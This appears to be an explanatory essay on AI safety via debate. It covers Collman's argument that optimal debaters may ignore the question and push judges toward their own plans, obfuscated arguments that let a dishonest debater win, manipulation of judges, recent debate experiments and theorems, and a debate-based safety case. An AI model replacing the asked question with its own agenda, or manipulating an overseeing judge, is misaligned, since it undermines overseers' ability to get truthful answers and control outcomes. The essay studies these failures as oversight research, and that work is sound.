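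A comment on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues describes an idea from the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant for getting open-ended answers out of yes/no questions. The question's meaning is made to depend on what a debater thinks the asker should do, such as what to eat tonight, so a "yes" stands for a whole recommendation. Someone replied that they were unsure whether this would work under the team's way of defining questions, and added that there may be only one question, "what should I do?" Collman's judge is already asking something very close to that. If the trick works, limiting debates to yes/no questions no longer keeps plans out of the answers.

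### A judge who isn't human

Collman thinks reliable answers from highly capable debaters seem to require a non-human judge in every debate. A model that predicts human verdicts isn't enough, because it will also predict the verdicts in Bob's favor. The judge would have to use debate to further human values within certain constraints, instead of applying those values to each decision. Collman doesn't know how to build such a judge, though he thinks there may be an approach he would trust. He also suggests that arguments about human motives may not apply to a corrigible assistant (an AI system that accepts correction).

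The later paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the judge as either a human or "a weaker, trusted model". But it is hard to establish that trust, because the model has to evaluate open questions and follow its instructions while more capable systems argue against following them. Developers who could build such a judge would already have solved part of the problem they want debate to solve. The procedure H in the 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty, but only for questions where someone can specify the check.

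### An unpublished design

Collman also had his own design, which the fund manager Adam Gleave describes in the 2021 grant report by Bergal and colleagues. According to Gleave, it splits the debater into separate agents and puts one behind a veil of ignorance, a term from political philosophy for choosing without knowing one's own position. Gleave says Collman argued that this leads to better equilibria. Gleave found the approach promising but couldn't fully assess it because there was no detailed write-up.

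Collman doesn't appear to have published one since. His only post in LessWrong's *Debate (AI safety technique)*, an index of forum posts with entries up to March 2026, is the one from January 2021. Gleave doesn't say what the agent behind the veil doesn't know. It could be the question, which side the agent is on, or something else, so it is impossible to tell how much of the problem the design would remove.

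### Which repairs remove the most

A suitable non-human judge would remove the whole problem, but nobody has one for open questions. Restricting the answers ranks second and is the best option available now, because it works with ordinary human judges whenever the answers can be listed in advance. Judging one step at a time ranks third, since it leaves debaters little space to argue for breaking the rules. A rule-bound human judge ranks slightly lower, because a debater with enough space may change that judge's mind. Both probably only delay the problem until debaters become more capable. A judge who follows the rules with probability p does as well as a rule-bound one if p stays above one half, and achieves nothing if p is below it. An advocate can help only when p is already close to one half. Hiding the output helps least, because it removes an argument that Bob doesn't need.

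## What later work on debate tests and assumes

In the 2021 grant report from Collman's funders, by Bergal and colleagues, Adam Gleave wrote that Collman had identified "a novel problem" and that he was glad it was now in the literature, but he thought there were "more pressing challenges for debate". Gleave didn't say which challenges he meant, but the best known at the time was the problem of obfuscated arguments. Collman had been close to that work. In 2020, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, credited him with helping to develop the structured debate rules.

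An obfuscated argument contains an error that both debaters know exists but neither can find. Suppose the question is whether a huge number x is prime, and x is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of her ten claims is false but can only guess which. Alice then splits the range he picks into ten more. After six rounds, Bob's chance of having found a factor is about two in a million, so the dishonest debater almost always wins. Bob avoided this problem in the prime-counting game only because he had unlimited computing power.

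Obfuscation differs from Collman's problem because the judge wants to follow the instructions but can't tell what they require. Solving it therefore won't necessarily help with non-answers, and later theorists have concentrated on obfuscation.

### Experiments that keep debaters to the question

In 2024, Zachary Kenton, Rohin Shah and others at Google DeepMind had language models debate questions with two possible answers before judges that were mostly weaker models. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task. It clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. Kenton and colleagues prompted the debaters to argue but didn't train them on the verdicts. The judges had to pick one of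 the two answers, so they couldn't reward a reply about something else.

Human judges have worked under the same restriction. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debates about a story that the judge couldn't read. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team as debaters. A judge who guessed would have been right 50% of the time. Collman's argument also concerns human judges, but these debaters had nothing more important to offer them than facts about a story.

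*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trains its debaters, which Kenton and colleagues did not do. Each debater again defends one of the alternative answers, so even if it talks about another subject, a win for the debater counts as a win for its answer.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which a model wrote its own answers. The proposer wrote solutions to programming problems and grid puzzles and defended them. A critic, which was another copy of the same model, decided independently whether to agree and gave its reasons. A weaker model then labelled each solution correct or incorrect. For comparison, other judges heard only the proposer. The tasks had known solutions, so a program could check every label.

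The table shows the change in macro-F1, which weights a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own when its verdict was right.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, proposer only | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
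| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In one problem, a program had to decide whether a tree with n nodes could have a requested total s. It ruled out only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. After the critic pointed this out, the judge worked through the case n = 3, s = 3, found that the minimum was 5, and changed its verdict. In one of the failures, the critic correctly said that a program broke down at n = 0, but the judge hallucinated a special case for zero and approved the program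 anyway.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time without seeing the later rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank when they used a simpler judge prompt.

In principle, a proposer could have answered a programming problem with a plan for preventing the next pandemic and the judge could have labelled it "correct", but the judge had no reason to do so. Nobody trained the debaters on these labels, so the verdict would not have taught them to give such answers, and the checking program would have counted it as an error. Elasky and colleagues don't discuss Collman's argument, but they want to move on to research proposals and other tasks with no clear right answer, where the line between answering a question and replacing it is less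 clear. A proposer might win there by answering a better question without saying so, and the judge would not have broken any rule. This resembles the early stages of the drift Collman expects.

There may be relevant unpublished results. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the effort of Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team goes into empirical work on debate, which the team has not yet published.

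Collman ended his post by asking how to test the Question-Ignoring Argument without assuming its conclusion. The argument remains untested, because no published experiment appears to combine free-form replies, a human judge who cares about the consequences, and debaters trained on the judge's verdicts.

### What the theorems take for granted

Debaters can't avoid obfuscation by writing out every step. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version of a computation that a human can check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own version is short. Debaters therefore need a way to explore only a small part of the human-checkable version.

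*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining question, and Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error.

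Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which one it is. Bob gives each a 0.1 probability of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. She earns almost nothing because her own obfuscation prevents her from identifying where Bob is wrong.

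The disadvantage is that Bob can also defeat some good arguments by doubting many subclaims a little. Alice therefore needs a stable argument. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most

ρ · ε,

where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. Suppose two thirds of all studies say that a drug works, and the conclusion depends on the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead needs all of q subclaims to be true, ρ is q.

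Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can win against any Bob, provided she can answer every subclaim herself. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who limits her winnings on average, even if her argument is unstable. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice when there are few subclaims. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

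*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. Alice now has to state an answer to every subclaim. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her but the majority don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a random pick finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 of 99 support her, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob wins by pointing this out.

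With d levels of argument, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d). For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, and 300 repetitions raise it above 99%. Checking every branch would take 99³, or nearly a million, human judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgments and can't examine how people reach them.

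Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. This doesn't necessarily contradict Collman's expectation that optimal debaters will ignore the question, because Alice's reply to the main question is a single bit, yes or no, which leaves no room for a plan. The theorems also replace human judgment with a function O, which returns one bit for each question u, much as H did in the 2018 theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe each call to O as "querying human judgement on a particular question".

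Both theorems require O to be a function of the question, but they don't require O(u) to be a sincere answer to u. If people answered each question with whichever bit seemed likely to do the most good, the theorems would still hold as long as that choice depended only on the question's wording. But "correct" in these theorems means correct given the outputs of O, so debate would reliably work out what those answers imply, which needn't be true. If people's choices also depended on earlier speeches or on what the debaters would learn, O would not be a function of the question, and the theorems would not apply.

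The protocols make Collman's problem less likely in practice, as do other formats that show the judge one step at a time. But Alice helps write the final question and could try to include an appeal to the judge in its wording. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't mention Collman in their review of earlier work, and Li and colleagues don't cite him. Li and colleagues suggest looking beyond the black box, but to reduce the number of judgments rather than to model what the judge wants.

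### "Good human input" in the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute outline one for a company that uses an AI system in its own AI research. The system works for perhaps twelve hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, then returns something like a research paper.

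The argument requires that debate training bring the system close to optimal play, and that optimal play produce correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. Training continues during use to keep the error rate from rising. The argument also requires a setting where a few errors can't cause a disaster.

Collman's objection concerns the link between optimal play and correct answers, which depends on what Buhl and colleagues call "good human input". This means that human judgments, or a model's predictions of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, so the danger is systematic error. Buhl and colleagues mention emotions, cognitive biases and failures of reasoning as possible causes. They suggest measuring the error in trial debates, for example in mathematics, where researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers,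 and they expect this to be one of the most challenging parts of the case. None of their claims or listed weaknesses refers to Collman's argument.

A judge who rewards non-answers makes a systematic error, because debaters can learn to count on it. Trials in mathematics would probably not reveal it. This judge knows the right answer and rewards it unless a debater offers something more valuable, which no debater will do in a trial with today's debaters and little at stake.

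Some details of Buhl and colleagues' proposal would help with Collman's problem. The judge is asked whether the paper is informative relative to the original question, and a paper on another subject fails if the judge answers sincerely. Buhl and colleagues also assume that the system is not extremely superhuman, and they exclude questions that involve value judgments. But in AI research, a debater may well know something more important than the answer, such as a flaw in the debate training itself.

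Readers of a forum version of the safety case questioned its assumptions about judges. One asked why debate is necessary at all if human input is good. An author replied that debate makes good input easier to get, because the judge sees flaws that people might not have found and has to assess only one subclaim. Another reader expected superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge". An author was also unsure, but thought that honesty has an advantage when a debater can lose on a single manipulative argument and can't hide it among many others. That reply is reasonable for deception but less reassuring for Collman's case, where the non-answer may be true and contain nothing to expose.

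Wei Dai worried that debates would raise kinds of questions that judges had never considered and that people can answer only through slow philosophical reflection, if at all. Irving broadly agreed. He hoped to assume that people are usually right about familiar questions, and to design debates that report uncertainty when they move too far from those questions. He conceded that the method won't be competitive if too many important questions are too far from familiar ones. Reporting uncertainty in this way might also catch a debate about "2 + 2" that has turned into a debate about human extinction, though it would have more trouble if the subject changed gradually.

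### Whether debate research makes AI safer

Commenting in 2024 on the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Collman asked why anyone should expect research on debate to reduce the danger from AI. He thought it more likely to lead first to an approach that many people believe works but that then fails catastrophically. He was concerned about risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when something seems safer. Encouraging results might lead developers to build more capable systems sooner, or governments to stop pressing for stronger safeguards.

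Shah replied that he didn't see why this wasn't "a fully general counterargument to alignment work". All such work leaves some failures unsolved, so by the same reasoning, researchers shouldn't solve any. He doubted that the people who introduced seat belts spent much time on risk compensation, but he thought safety work in other fields had still reduced risk.

Collman answered that he wasn't against safety work but wanted risk compensation to count for much more when choosing it. He thought AI differed from cars because people can build it without understanding it, and because a single failure might be irreversible. Fixing the problems that researchers understand could then lower the perceived risk far more than the actual risk. Shah didn't think these differences showed that risk compensation would have a large effect. He also distinguished it from opportunity cost, the loss of stronger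 measures that people might otherwise have taken, and thought that loss was small because those measures were unlikely anyway. He put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%.

Collman didn't find that figure unreasonable. He thought their main disagreement was about how necessary the stronger measures were. With 25 years available, he would have supported most practical approaches, including debate. As things stood, he gave about a 25% chance that, without a huge slowdown, there was any low-risk way to solve alignment with the help of AI assistants, and a lower chance that people would find and follow it. Shah was right that Collman hadn't shown how strongly developers react to reassuring results, but Shah had no measurements of AI developers either and relied on the experience of other industries.

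This dispute is separate from the 2021 argument, which concerns obvious failures, such as a system answering "What is 2 + 2?" with a plan to save the world. In 2024 Collman was worried about failures that people notice too late. Developers could prevent non-answers by giving debaters a fixed list of replies, but by his later reasoning, that success might make developers too confident in debate.
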